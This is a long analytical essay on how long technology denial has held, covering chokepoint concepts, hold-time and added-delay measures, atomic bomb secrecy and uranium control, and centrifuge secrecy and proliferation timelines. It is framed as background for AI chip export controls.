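# How long technology denial has held: the historical record and what it suggests for AI computing power

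## What a technology chokepoint is and how its duration is measured

Technology denial is the refusal by a state or group of states to let another state have a technology, its parts, or the knowledge to make it. The United States tried to keep the methods of making atomic bombs to itself after 1945. During the Cold War it joined its allies in refusing advanced computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc, and since 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment that makes them. The state or group that withholds the technology is the holder, and the state denied it is the rival. A country can be the rival in one case and the holder in another. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a case in which China is the holder. China produces about 99 percent of the world's raw gallium, a metal that some chips need. It put gallium under export licensing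 in 2023 and banned sales to the United States the next year.

How long a denial has to last depends on what the holder wants from it. Goswami points out in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* that aims range from keeping a technology away for good to a short delay that brings the rival to the bargaining table. A four-year denial would fail at the first aim but might achieve the second. A denial's duration therefore has to be measured before its success is judged.

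### Chokepoints

Denial is most likely to work at a chokepoint, an input to a technology that one or a few suppliers control and that a rival cannot easily replace. The political scientists Farrell and Newman gave the idea its current form in *Weaponised interdependence* (2019). They started with networks such as SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. Firms gain by using the hub that everyone else uses, so traffic gathers at a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can then shut an adversary out, which Farrell and Newman called the "chokepoint effect". Even a state with the hub on its soil needs laws and agencies that let it order the hub's owner to cut someone off. They argue that the United States and its allies could do this in financial messaging, but that Washington lacked the institutions to do it on the internet.

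Many large suppliers are not chokepoints, because their customers can replace them. If Australia stopped selling coal to China, for example, Chinese buyers would be angry and pay more, but they would find coal elsewhere, according to a cover story from the Japan Economic Foundation. Dollar clearing, the system that settles payments in dollars, is a chokepoint because a global bank that loses access to it has no alternative.

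Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares (sᵢ) and multiplies the sum by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. Usage of the leading AI models scores about 1,150. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100. The extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chips score 10,000 because one Dutch company, ASML, makes them all. A high score indicates a chokepoint only if buyers have no way around the step, which is why Akimitsu scores single steps in the supply chain rather than broad industries.

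A chokepoint does harm mostly by cutting off supply rather than by raising prices. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Gallium is a negligible share of a chip's cost, so even a steep rise in its price barely makes the chip more expensive. But without gallium, a manufacturer cannot make a chip that needs it.

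None of this measures how long a chokepoint lasts. Market share shows who can refuse to supply a rival today, but the refusal may be effective for a month or for twenty years. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the power of a chokepoint also depends on switching costs, inventories, the time it takes to build new capacity, and qualification periods, during which a factory tests a new supplier's part before relying on it. A stockpile gives the rival some time to build capacity and qualify new parts before it runs short.

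### What a holder can withhold

A holder can withhold secrets, materials, finished goods, components, production tools and skilled people. A rival can use a finished good, such as a computer, as it is. A component goes into something the rival assembles itself, and a production tool makes components. The US Central Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology* (1982) includes most of these in its definition of technology, which runs from know-how and critical materials through manufacturing and test equipment to end products. The definition leaves out people, although they turn out to matter a good deal.

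For *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had four groups of specialists study airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how was far more important to guard than products. Selling a product does not usually pass on current manufacturing methods, but setting up a factory for the buyer and teaching its staff does, and the seller cannot take that knowledge back. The Board also singled out "keystone" equipment, the special machine a rival needs to complete a production line when it can get all the other machines as general-purpose equipment.

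Most of these specialists came from companies that stood to gain from freer product sales, which is a reason for some caution. But the task force also asked for tighter control of factory deals and training, and industrial firms sold those too.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and can't get from drawings or documents, so the holder of a technology withholds it mainly by keeping its engineers from working for a rival. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Soviet Union had very little access to American computer engineers. Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two Americans who went to work there, were rare exceptions. Chinese recruiters have been much more successful, hiring specialists from ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

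### Four supplier regimes

When several states can supply the same thing, a rival refused by one can buy it from another. A supplier regime is an agreement among such states to restrict the same exports. Four such regimes recur in the history of technology denial.

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) ran from 1949 to 1994. Its 17 members, including the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, restricted exports of military and dual-use (both civilian and military) technology to the Soviet bloc and China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes the arrangement as an informal "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty.

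The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from 1975 and has 48 participating governments. They restrict exports of nuclear material, reactors, and enrichment and reprocessing plants, and since 1992 they have also restricted dual-use goods with nuclear uses. The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each government decides on its own export licences.

The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Its members restrict missile technology, especially rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, though they too have no legal obligation to do so.

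The Wassenaar Arrangement, which followed CoCom in 1996, began with 33 members and now has 42. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, names no target state, and lets each member decide whether to approve a sale.

None of the four rests on a treaty. The lack of a treaty, together with members' commercial interests, helped to erode CoCom. But a control list that doesn't bind governments still binds companies once a government writes it into domestic law. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026), the European Commission updated the EU's control list in September 2026 to match decisions that Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a third grouping had taken in 2025. European exporters now need authorisation to ship, for example, equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking.

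The same country can be a holder of one technology and a rival in another, so these roles have to be assigned separately for each technology. The Soviet Union was CoCom's main target but also a founder of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China joined that group in 2004 but remains outside Wassenaar.

### Hold time and its finish lines

Hold time is the number of years from the start of denial until the rival has its own equivalent. Denial begins once the holder has the technology and refuses it to that rival, so the years the holder spends developing it don't count. If a state sells a machine freely for ten years and then bans exports, denial begins with the ban. Secrecy counts as refusal even if the rival never asks for the technology. Each rival has its own hold time, since a holder may sell to one country what it refuses to another.

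The founding year of a supplier regime is often the wrong starting point for measuring how long denial lasted. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using, according to Goswami, plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both meant for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was created in response, so its founding cannot mark the start of any effort to prevent that test.

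The hold time ends only when the rival makes its own version, so smuggled goods don't count. This limits the measure, because a smuggled computer calculates as well as a licensed one, and Galeev and Sastry list mainframes and supercomputers that the Soviet side smuggled in during the CoCom years. A long hold time therefore shows that the rival could not make the technology, but not whether it had to do without it.

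The end of a chokepoint can be dated to any of three events. *First success* is when the rival's version first works, in a test, a flight or a prototype. *Steady production* is when the rival makes its version reliably and in useful numbers. *Parity* is when the rival matches the holder's current best product, which by then may be much better than the one first denied.

Suppose a holder builds its first high-precision grinding machine in 1958 and refuses a rival's request to buy one in 1960. The hold time is counted from that refusal. The rival's engineers get a prototype working in 1966, but it breaks down constantly, and their factory does not produce dependable machines until 1972. By then the holder has developed two newer generations, and the rival does not match its newest model until 1984. The hold time is 6 years to first success, 12 to steady production and 24 to parity. Two historians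 could therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the embargo failed within 6 years or held for 24.

Which milestone should mark the end of a chokepoint depends on the technology. One nuclear test changes how other states treat the country that carried it out, but one working jet engine changes very little because an air force needs hundreds of them. For computers and chips, where the best product improves every year or two, the holder may care most about when the denied country reaches parity, which is also the hardest date to establish.

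### Added delay

A hold time includes years that the rival would have needed in any case. Added delay is the part that denial caused:

D = H − H₀

H is the hold time, and H₀ is the time the rival would have needed without denial, both measured to the same finish line. Because the case is invented, we can stipulate H₀. Suppose that, with imported machines to study and foreign technicians to ask, the rival would have reached the three finish lines in 4, 7 and 21 years.

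| Finish line | Year reached | H | H₀ | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 1966 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Steady production | 1972 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Parity | 1984 | 24 | 21 | 3 |

The case with the longest hold time is not the one with the longest added delay. The embargo added three of the 24 years the rival took to reach parity. Most of the 24 years came from the holder's own progress and the rival's weaknesses.

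Historians can find H, at least approximately, from the dates of refusals, tests and deliveries, but not H₀, which belongs to a history that did not happen. The Soviet Union, for example, stayed behind the West in computing and electronics for decades under the CoCom embargo, but its economy was also bad at absorbing and spreading the foreign technology it did obtain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that the controls likely mattered, but that their effect is hard to separate from this inefficiency, which may have been the larger cause. The economist Philip Hanson, whom the article cites as the authority, says only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Any figure for added delay is therefore an estimate that depends on a judgement about H₀.

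Even so, the formula limits what anyone can claim. H₀ cannot be less than zero, so D cannot be more than H. If a rival succeeded in six years, denial delayed it by six years at most. D has no lower limit and can be negative, because a rival that can buy a machine has less reason to build one, and a refusal may push it into a programme it would otherwise have put off. Goswami suggests that speeding up the creation of alternatives may be among the main effects of denial.

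"Without denial" also has to specify whether the rival can only buy the product or is also taught to make it, because the two lead to different values of H₀. If the Defense Science Board was right that product sales seldom pass on current manufacturing methods, a rival free to import the finished good might take nearly as long to make its own as a rival under embargo. A ban on finished goods could then greatly reduce the rival's use of them while adding little to the time it needs to become a producer.

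### Unfinished cases and base rates

A case is unfinished if the rival has not yet reached the line being measured. Statisticians call such a case censored. Anyone studying the grinding machine in 1980 could have said only that the hold time to parity was "at least 20 years"; the true figure turned out to be 24. The case was already finished for steady production, which the rival had reached in 1972. Leaving out unfinished cases would make denial look shorter-lived than it is, because the longest holds are the most likely to be still running. In an unfinished case, even the upper limit on added delay is unknown, because H is still growing.

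Hold times are useful to collect because they give forecasters a base rate to start from, meaning how often, or after how long, something happened in comparable past cases. If rivals in ten similar cases had typically taken eight years to reach steady production, a forecast for an eleventh would start near eight years and move up or down for whatever is unusual about that case. A base rate of hold times helps predict when a rival will reach steady production, but estimating the added delay also requires some idea of H₀.

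Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, attempted a similar comparison of early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, and found that the advantage was short for radar and long for stealth. Three cases are too few for a base rate, and Brow was timing military advantage, which a state can have without denying technology to anyone. But Brow stresses that an advantage depends on the rival, and the same is true of denial. A lead over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to get and lasts longer than a lead over a near-equal, so hold times from small states under missile controls would be a poor starting point for a forecast about China.

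## The atomic bomb: secrecy and control of uranium

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945, when it tested the first one, until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. To prolong this monopoly, it kept the methods of making a bomb secret and joined Britain in buying up uranium, the raw material, wherever it could. Both measures failed sooner than the officials behind them expected, and Brow calls the American advantage relatively short.

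The secrecy extended to allies. British scientists had led the way in arguing that a bomb was feasible, and more than twenty of them worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the collaboration, as MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*, and the British had to leave their written records behind.

### Uranium ore

In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel, on the world market. Its chairman was General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, the Trust bought about 1,560 tonnes of ore from the Belgian Congo in 1944, and Groves had deposited $37.5 million in its account by 1947.

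By the end of 1945 the effort looked successful for current uranium production but much weaker for future supply. In a letter of 3 December, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), Groves reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium then being produced. They held only 35 percent of the large low-grade deposits that might be mined in ten years or more if cost were no object, and Russia and Argentina held the rest. Groves judged the Russian ore far inferior and thought it would probably stay in the ground unless the Soviet government ignored costs. He also conceded that nobody could control all the world's uranium.

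Stalin did ignore costs. In January 1946 he told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, to spare no expense, according to the historian David Holloway in an interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (*David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). By 1951, Holloway said, more than 600,000 people worked on the programme in some way. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mostly in East Germany, and over 100,000 more prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Some of the Soviet ore contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while the high-grade ore that the United States had cornered contained 50 percent or more, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

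The shortage was serious at first. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. A search party sent to Germany that May had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a small town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from territory that was due to pass to the Soviet occupation zone. If 100 tons saved a year, the American removal of 1,000 tons probably delayed the Soviet programme. The shortage eased in 1946, when the Soviet side found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in its zone of Germany.

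*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) explains that control of the ore could not have lasted because, although high-grade ore was scarce in the 1940s, low-grade ore is too plentiful for anyone to control. Uranium was therefore a chokepoint only for buyers who cared about the price. The 97 percent in Groves's letter described the uranium market in 1945, but a state willing to put hundreds of thousands of people to work could produce its own.

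### What the Soviet Union learned

Soviet spies were inside the programme well before the first bomb was built. In the autumn of 1941 Moscow received the findings of the MAUD report, a secret British study that judged a bomb feasible. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Ord cites a Soviet estimate that the spies supplied some 10,000 typed pages. Historians were still identifying the spies decades later. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) describes one who had stayed hidden for 70 years.

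The American government also published a good deal itself. Groves knew that scientists would scatter after the war and that some of what they knew would leak out. He commissioned an official account, the Smyth Report, to separate what anyone could now discuss from what remained a crime to reveal. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Ord thinks the report would have been a great help to most countries but of little use to the Soviet Union, which mainly used it to check what its spies had said. But the second printing left out a sentence about a problem in running reactors, and Soviet readers who compared the two versions line by line learned from the omission that the problem was important.

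The secret with the largest effect on governments was probably whether a bomb could be made at all. Before August 1945, a government that funded a bomb programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. Hiroshima showed every government that a bomb could be made, and no secrecy law could have hidden this once the United States had decided to use the weapon. The Soviet programme had been little more than laboratory work until then. Stalin made it the state's highest priority on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

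### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

Groves expected the monopoly to last a long time. In December 1945 he told a public meeting in Washington that the bomb was a problem for their grandchildren. In a 1948 magazine article, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he still said that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skills and scientists to come close to the American achievement.

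Many scientists gave shorter estimates. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast of five years, or about 1951. But Arthur Compton, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had run one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least four more years and might not have a bomb before 1970.

American intelligence analysts' early forecasts of the first Soviet atomic bomb were more accurate than their later ones. Steury reconstructs these forecasts. In October 1946 the analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they thought it doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. British intelligence had forecast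 January 1951. Counted from 1945, the Americans' most probable date implied a hold time of eight years, twice the actual one.

The analysts' main mistake was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviet Union had. From December 1946, a source in a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, a metal used in refining uranium. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. But the analysts trusted geological surveys from before the war, according to which the Soviet Union could not possibly have so much ore.

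In forecasting how long denial would hold, the analysts also assumed that it was already working. A March 1948 report blamed Western export controls for a shortage of laboratory equipment at Soviet plants. (Steury attributes these controls to CoCom and dates them to 1946, three years before CoCom began.) Until at least 1950, the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

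Steury also blames the analysts for using the American programme as a timetable, but the dates suggest that it was a good one. The United States took two years and seven months to get from its first experimental reactor, in December 1942, to its first bomb test. The Soviet Union took two years and eight months, from December 1946 to August 1949. In June 1947 the analysts applied the American pace to a worst case in which the Soviet Union had just started its first small reactor, and arrived at January 1950, only four months late. They erred in assuming that the reactor had started half a year later than it had, and in treating the result as the earliest possible date.

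The bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedule. Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947, and Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, had to write to Stalin to explain the delay.

### From one test to a stockpile

The Soviet hold time to first success was four years. Steady production is harder to date because good figures for the early Soviet stockpile are scarce. Holloway mentions about 1,000 American bombs in 1953 and a Soviet stockpile about a tenth the size of the American one around 1954. That makes roughly a hundred Soviet bombs, a usable stockpile by most standards. The Soviet Union therefore reached steady production between 1949 and 1954, a hold time of at most about nine years. American analysts in 1946 had expected a Soviet stockpile by 1956, which was more accurate than their successors' forecast of the first test.

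The two endpoints differ partly because the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium, its second route to a bomb, until 1951. It built its first bomb from plutonium, which reactors produce.

### How much time espionage saved

By most estimates, spying saved the Soviet bomb programme two years or less. Holloway believes it saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. Ord gives the usual range as one to two years and traces the higher figure to the historian Richard Rhodes. In Rhodes's account, spies told Moscow in March 1943 that reactors could make plutonium for a bomb, which Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned only in August 1945.

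The two-year figure looks high if it rests mainly on that early tip. In 1943 the Soviet project had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and it could get hardly any uranium, so it could not have turned a 29-month head start into 29 months of progress. Fuchs's description of the finished bomb arrived at a better time, just before the crash programme began, and it meant the Soviet team did not have to pursue as many approaches at once as the Americans had. Even so, Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet bomb laboratory, said it did not greatly reduce the experimental work. His scientists could not be sure the description was reliable, so they repeated the calculations and experiments.

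The hydrogen bomb is a partial check on how much espionage mattered, because spies helped the Soviet Union much less with it. Holloway explains in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Fuchs passed on early American ideas that were unworkable, and Soviet physicists spent years pursuing them. They still tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. By then they had reactors, laboratories and a decade of experience, so the case does not show how they would have managed without spies in 1945. But it suggests that the Soviet Union would have had an atomic bomb by the early 1950s even without espionage. If espionage saved one to two years, perfect secrecy would have lengthened the hold time from four years to five or six.

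Secrecy and ore control together delayed the Soviet bomb by at most the four years between the first American and Soviet tests, and probably by less. Even with free access to American designs and Congolese ore, the Soviet Union would still have had to build reactors and factories in a country devastated by war. The Soviet programme took almost exactly as long as the American one to get from its first experimental reactor, in December 1946, to its first bomb test. If denial slowed the programme, it probably did so mostly before that reactor started, when uranium was hardest to get.

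### Britain, France and China

Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947 and tested it on 3 October 1952, six years after the Atomic Energy Act. The decision came less than a year after the Act, so the hold time is close to the time Britain took to build the bomb.

The French case is different because France had no weapons programme to delay for the first nine years of American secrecy. Its government did not commit itself to building a bomb until 1954, and it tested its first in February 1960, 15 years after the secrecy began. Nuclear weapons had political opponents in France, and many people thought that only a superpower could manage such a programme, a belief that the British test of 1952 undermined. American secrecy may have helped to put off the French decision by making the task look harder than it was.

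China first tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, about nine years after it began work. It had to deal with two holders of the technology, and one of them, the Soviet Union, was at first a supplier. In 1957 the Soviet Union agreed to provide a prototype bomb. It broke that promise and withdrew its experts in 1960, but by then it had supplied a reactor and design data for a uranium plant, and had trained thousands of Chinese engineers. China needed four more years, which can't be compared with the Soviet Union's own four because Chinese engineers were halfway through the job when the Soviet Union stopped helping.

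### Did each country have to reinvent the bomb?

The Soviet Union had a description of a working bomb by 1945 but still needed four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, attribute this to tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is not written down. Copying a document is much easier than writing it, but anyone who cannot work beside people with the skill has to learn it again, and there is no reason they should learn it faster than the first people did. If bomb-making depends heavily on such skill, later programmes should take about as long as the first, and attempts to copy a bomb should produce something a little different.

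The physicists at Los Alamos themselves underestimated the practical work. In 1942 they planned a laboratory for a few dozen people, but within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Khariton asked for 70 people to start the Soviet equivalent, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. The British had the best chance of making a quick copy, since their Los Alamos veterans could write a manual from memory. Fuchs, not yet exposed as a spy, remembered the most. Under a 1944 plan, all British atomic research was to have fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000, with over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. The bomb the British tested differed from the American design, and the Soviet copy also had small differences.

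The time each country took to build a bomb fits the argument. The United States needed about three years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, France six and China nine. But the countries with later programmes were also poorer than the United States, and that alone could explain much of the difference. The Soviet reactor that made plutonium for bombs started up only in June 1948, according to a review of Holloway's work in The New York Review of Books, and the test followed 14 months later. For most of the four years, Soviet designers had no fissile material for a bomb, however skilled they were.

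Comparing Britain with the Soviet Union raises a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge. Britain was the only one of the four countries whose scientists had worked in an earlier successful design team, which is how such knowledge is supposed to spread, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union. MacKenzie attributes part of the British delay to other government bodies that would not release skilled staff and to a lack of resources for producing bomb material. Stalin's programme had first claim on everything, so priority seems to have mattered more than personal experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that every first test outside the United States appears to have worked, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of their view.

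Stolen plans, a published report and even former colleagues did not let any of the four countries build a bomb faster than the country that had invented it. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Iraq was very successful at buying equipment abroad before the Gulf War of 1991, but still had to learn to operate it and had no bomb when the war ended. Losing the secret therefore did not end the hold time, because the rival still had years of industrial work ahead.

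The table shows each country's hold time, measured to its first success. From 1945, American secrecy applied to every country except Britain, so the count for the other three starts in that year. Counting from the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 would reduce China's hold time to 15 years but would not change its building time.

| Rival | Denial begins | Decision to build | First test | Hold time (years) | Of which before the decision | Of which building |
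|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 1947 | 1952 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| France | 1945 | 1954 | 1960 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| China | 1945 | about 1955 | 1964 | 19 | about 10 | about 9 |

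## Gas centrifuges: secret designs and controlled parts

The United States and Britain could not gain control of the world's uranium, but a state with ore still has to enrich the uranium before it can build a uranium bomb. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation*, a reactor needs 3 to 5 percent and a bomb about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 by spinning a uranium gas at high speed, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier atoms. One machine enriches very little, so a plant links many of them in a cascade.

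The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges but dropped them because they kept breaking down. It used gaseous diffusion instead, at a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear policy scholar at MIT quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), the plant had 12,000 workers at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a centrifuge plant able to supply one bomb a year would have fitted in a school cafeteria. The size and cost of diffusion plants had kept most states from enriching uranium. Once the centrifuge removed that barrier, states with the technology had to rely on keeping its design and parts to themselves.

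### From a blocked sale to a secrecy agreement

In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three centrifuges from a firm in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation, so the Brazilians had to ask the occupation authorities for permission. The machines were so weak that they would have needed many years to produce enough uranium for a bomb, but the State Department judged the sale contrary to American interests, and the authorities refused it. Burr (2015) reconstructs the affair from declassified documents in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*.

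The refusal gained a few years at most. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), Brazil had bought a number of machines several years before 1960. But Kemp's history of the centrifuge, a chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), dates Brazil's own development programme only to 1979. This gap fits the Defense Science Board's view that selling a product seldom teaches the buyer to make it.

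By the mid-1950s the best centrifuge design was Soviet. German and Austrian scientists whom the Soviet army had captured perfected it with Soviet colleagues in 1953, and when they were released in 1956 they could describe its principles from memory. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went to the University of Virginia in 1958 to rebuild the machine for the US Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission classified its own centrifuge research but published Zippe's reports, partly because it doubted the design's potential and partly because classifying a foreigner's work was inconvenient. According to Kemp's chapter, almost every later programme started from those reports.

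The Commission changed its mind in 1960. Its chairman, John McCone, doubted that anyone could keep the centrifuge secret, but thought the attempt "worth trying". He believed a country like Switzerland could develop one whenever it chose. During 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement to classify their work. The West Germans worried that secrecy would look like a weapons programme, and they were furious when the talks leaked to the trade press. British experts warned that others could already use published information to build centrifuges that were inefficient but worked.

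The United States held the secret closely. Burr cites a government count from late 1966, when 495 Americans had clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. But the agreement could protect only improvements made after Zippe's reports. For countries outside the agreement, denial began in 1960, and hold times in this section start from that year unless otherwise noted.

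In the 1970s the holders added export controls through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Historians usually trace the group to India's 1974 test, but Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department nuclear official at the time, told Kemp that Brazil's nuclear programme was the main impetus and that the Indian test only settled a discussion already under way. The group tightened its rules much later. The version of its guidelines circulated by the IAEA (2007) rules out nearly all sales of listed nuclear items to non-nuclear states that have not accepted the required international safeguards. It exempts contracts signed on or before 3 April 1992, and Pakistan had an enrichment plant long before that date.

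### The forecasts of 1960 and 1964

The Atomic Energy Commission asked its contractor Union Carbide how long other countries would need to build a small, secret centrifuge plant that could supply a bomb. Union Carbide's analysts sorted countries into three classes by industrial development and answered twice, in 1960 and 1964. The National Security Archive published both sets of estimates, in years:

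| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with such knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Little industry | Egypt, Pakistan | 8, with outside help | Not possible | 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 figures amount to an official estimate of how much delay secrecy would add. An industrial country would need five years if it knew about American work and eight if it didn't, so the analysts thought secrecy would delay the strongest rivals by about three years. They expected it to delay the middle group of countries by about two years and to stop the weakest group altogether unless someone helped.

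Oddly, the estimates for countries working alone rose after 1960, even though Union Carbide had in the meantime built a working cascade itself, with a team of no more than 15 people in 15 months. The analysts may have concluded that the work was harder than it had looked on paper, or that their own team had gained a great deal from Zippe, though his reports were available to everyone else too.

### Kemp's survey of national programmes

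In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) used the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries to ask whether controls on technology could still stop a state from enriching uranium. The research drew on interviews with the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

According to Kemp, 17 of the 20 countries started with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen developed centrifuges good enough for weapons without foreign help. The programmes with known dates took an average of 25 months, plus or minus 11, to develop a machine ready for mass production.

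Other accounts give slightly different numbers. MIT News' *3 Questions* and Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) mention 21 programmes, which could be right if one country ran two. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 countries that succeeded without help. The figures of 20 and 14 come from Kemp's own chapter, but 20 is too high as a count of successes because it includes Libya, whose programme never worked, according to a note by Kemp.

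The teams were small. The American and British programmes that began in 1960 each had no more than 15 technical staff, who knew almost nothing about centrifuges beforehand and used ordinary workshop equipment. Both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest of the independent ones, at almost six years, but it never had more than six people. Its time is also measured to a working cascade, which is a later stage than a finished design.

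These times are much shorter than those for the atomic bomb, where each new country took about as long as the first. The basic centrifuge was simpler to copy, and its inventor had written down how it worked. The centrifuge times are also shorter than Union Carbide's forecasts, although those covered a whole plant. Kemp estimates that a country could make the machines for a small plant in about another year, for a total of roughly three years, compared with Union Carbide's forecast of five to nine. That extra year is Kemp's calculation and is less well supported by the historical record.

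The phrase "without foreign assistance" needs qualifying. Six countries on Kemp's list got help from black-market suppliers: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Removing them leaves exactly 14, which are presumably the countries Kemp counts as independent. Those 14 include Britain, to which the United States deliberately transferred centrifuge technology in 1960, and Israel, whose students learned centrifuge physics from American experts. Nearly all of the other 12 had Zippe's reports.

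Eleven of the 14 were also rich or heavily industrial. The exceptions were Brazil, China and India. Union Carbide's analysts had placed Brazil and India in their middle class, and none of the countries they named as examples of the weakest class is among the 14. Kemp's conclusion that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge may well be true, since machine tools, computers and published research have improved since the 1960s. But it extrapolates from a record that hardly covers poor countries with little industry.

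Five of the 14 started so late that most of their hold time passed before they tried: Sweden in 1971, Italy and India in 1972, Japan in 1973 and Brazil in 1979. A country that started in 1972 and took the average two years had a hold time of 14 years, 12 of them before its engineers began, much like the French wait before deciding to build a bomb. Eight others had begun by 1961. One of them, China, was working on second-generation machines by 1964, so its hold time was at most four years. That same year, American intelligence analysts stated with conviction that China had no centrifuges.

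### Pakistan: stolen designs and foreign parts

In 1975, A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor, stole designs and information about suppliers. The designs belonged to Urenco, the enrichment consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Khan and his associates then bought equipment abroad through secret networks. The United States tried only half-heartedly to slow them because it had other Cold War priorities.

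*Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (Montgomery, 2025) cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge. Counted from the theft, that puts first success at about 1981. By around 1983 Pakistan could produce enough uranium for one bomb every two years, so that year is a reasonable date for steady production. The hold time from 1960 was therefore about 21 years to first success and 23 to steady production, but these milestones came only about six and eight years after the theft. Union Carbide's analysts had put Pakistan in their weakest class and estimated that such countries would need about nine years with outside help, which was nearly right in this case.

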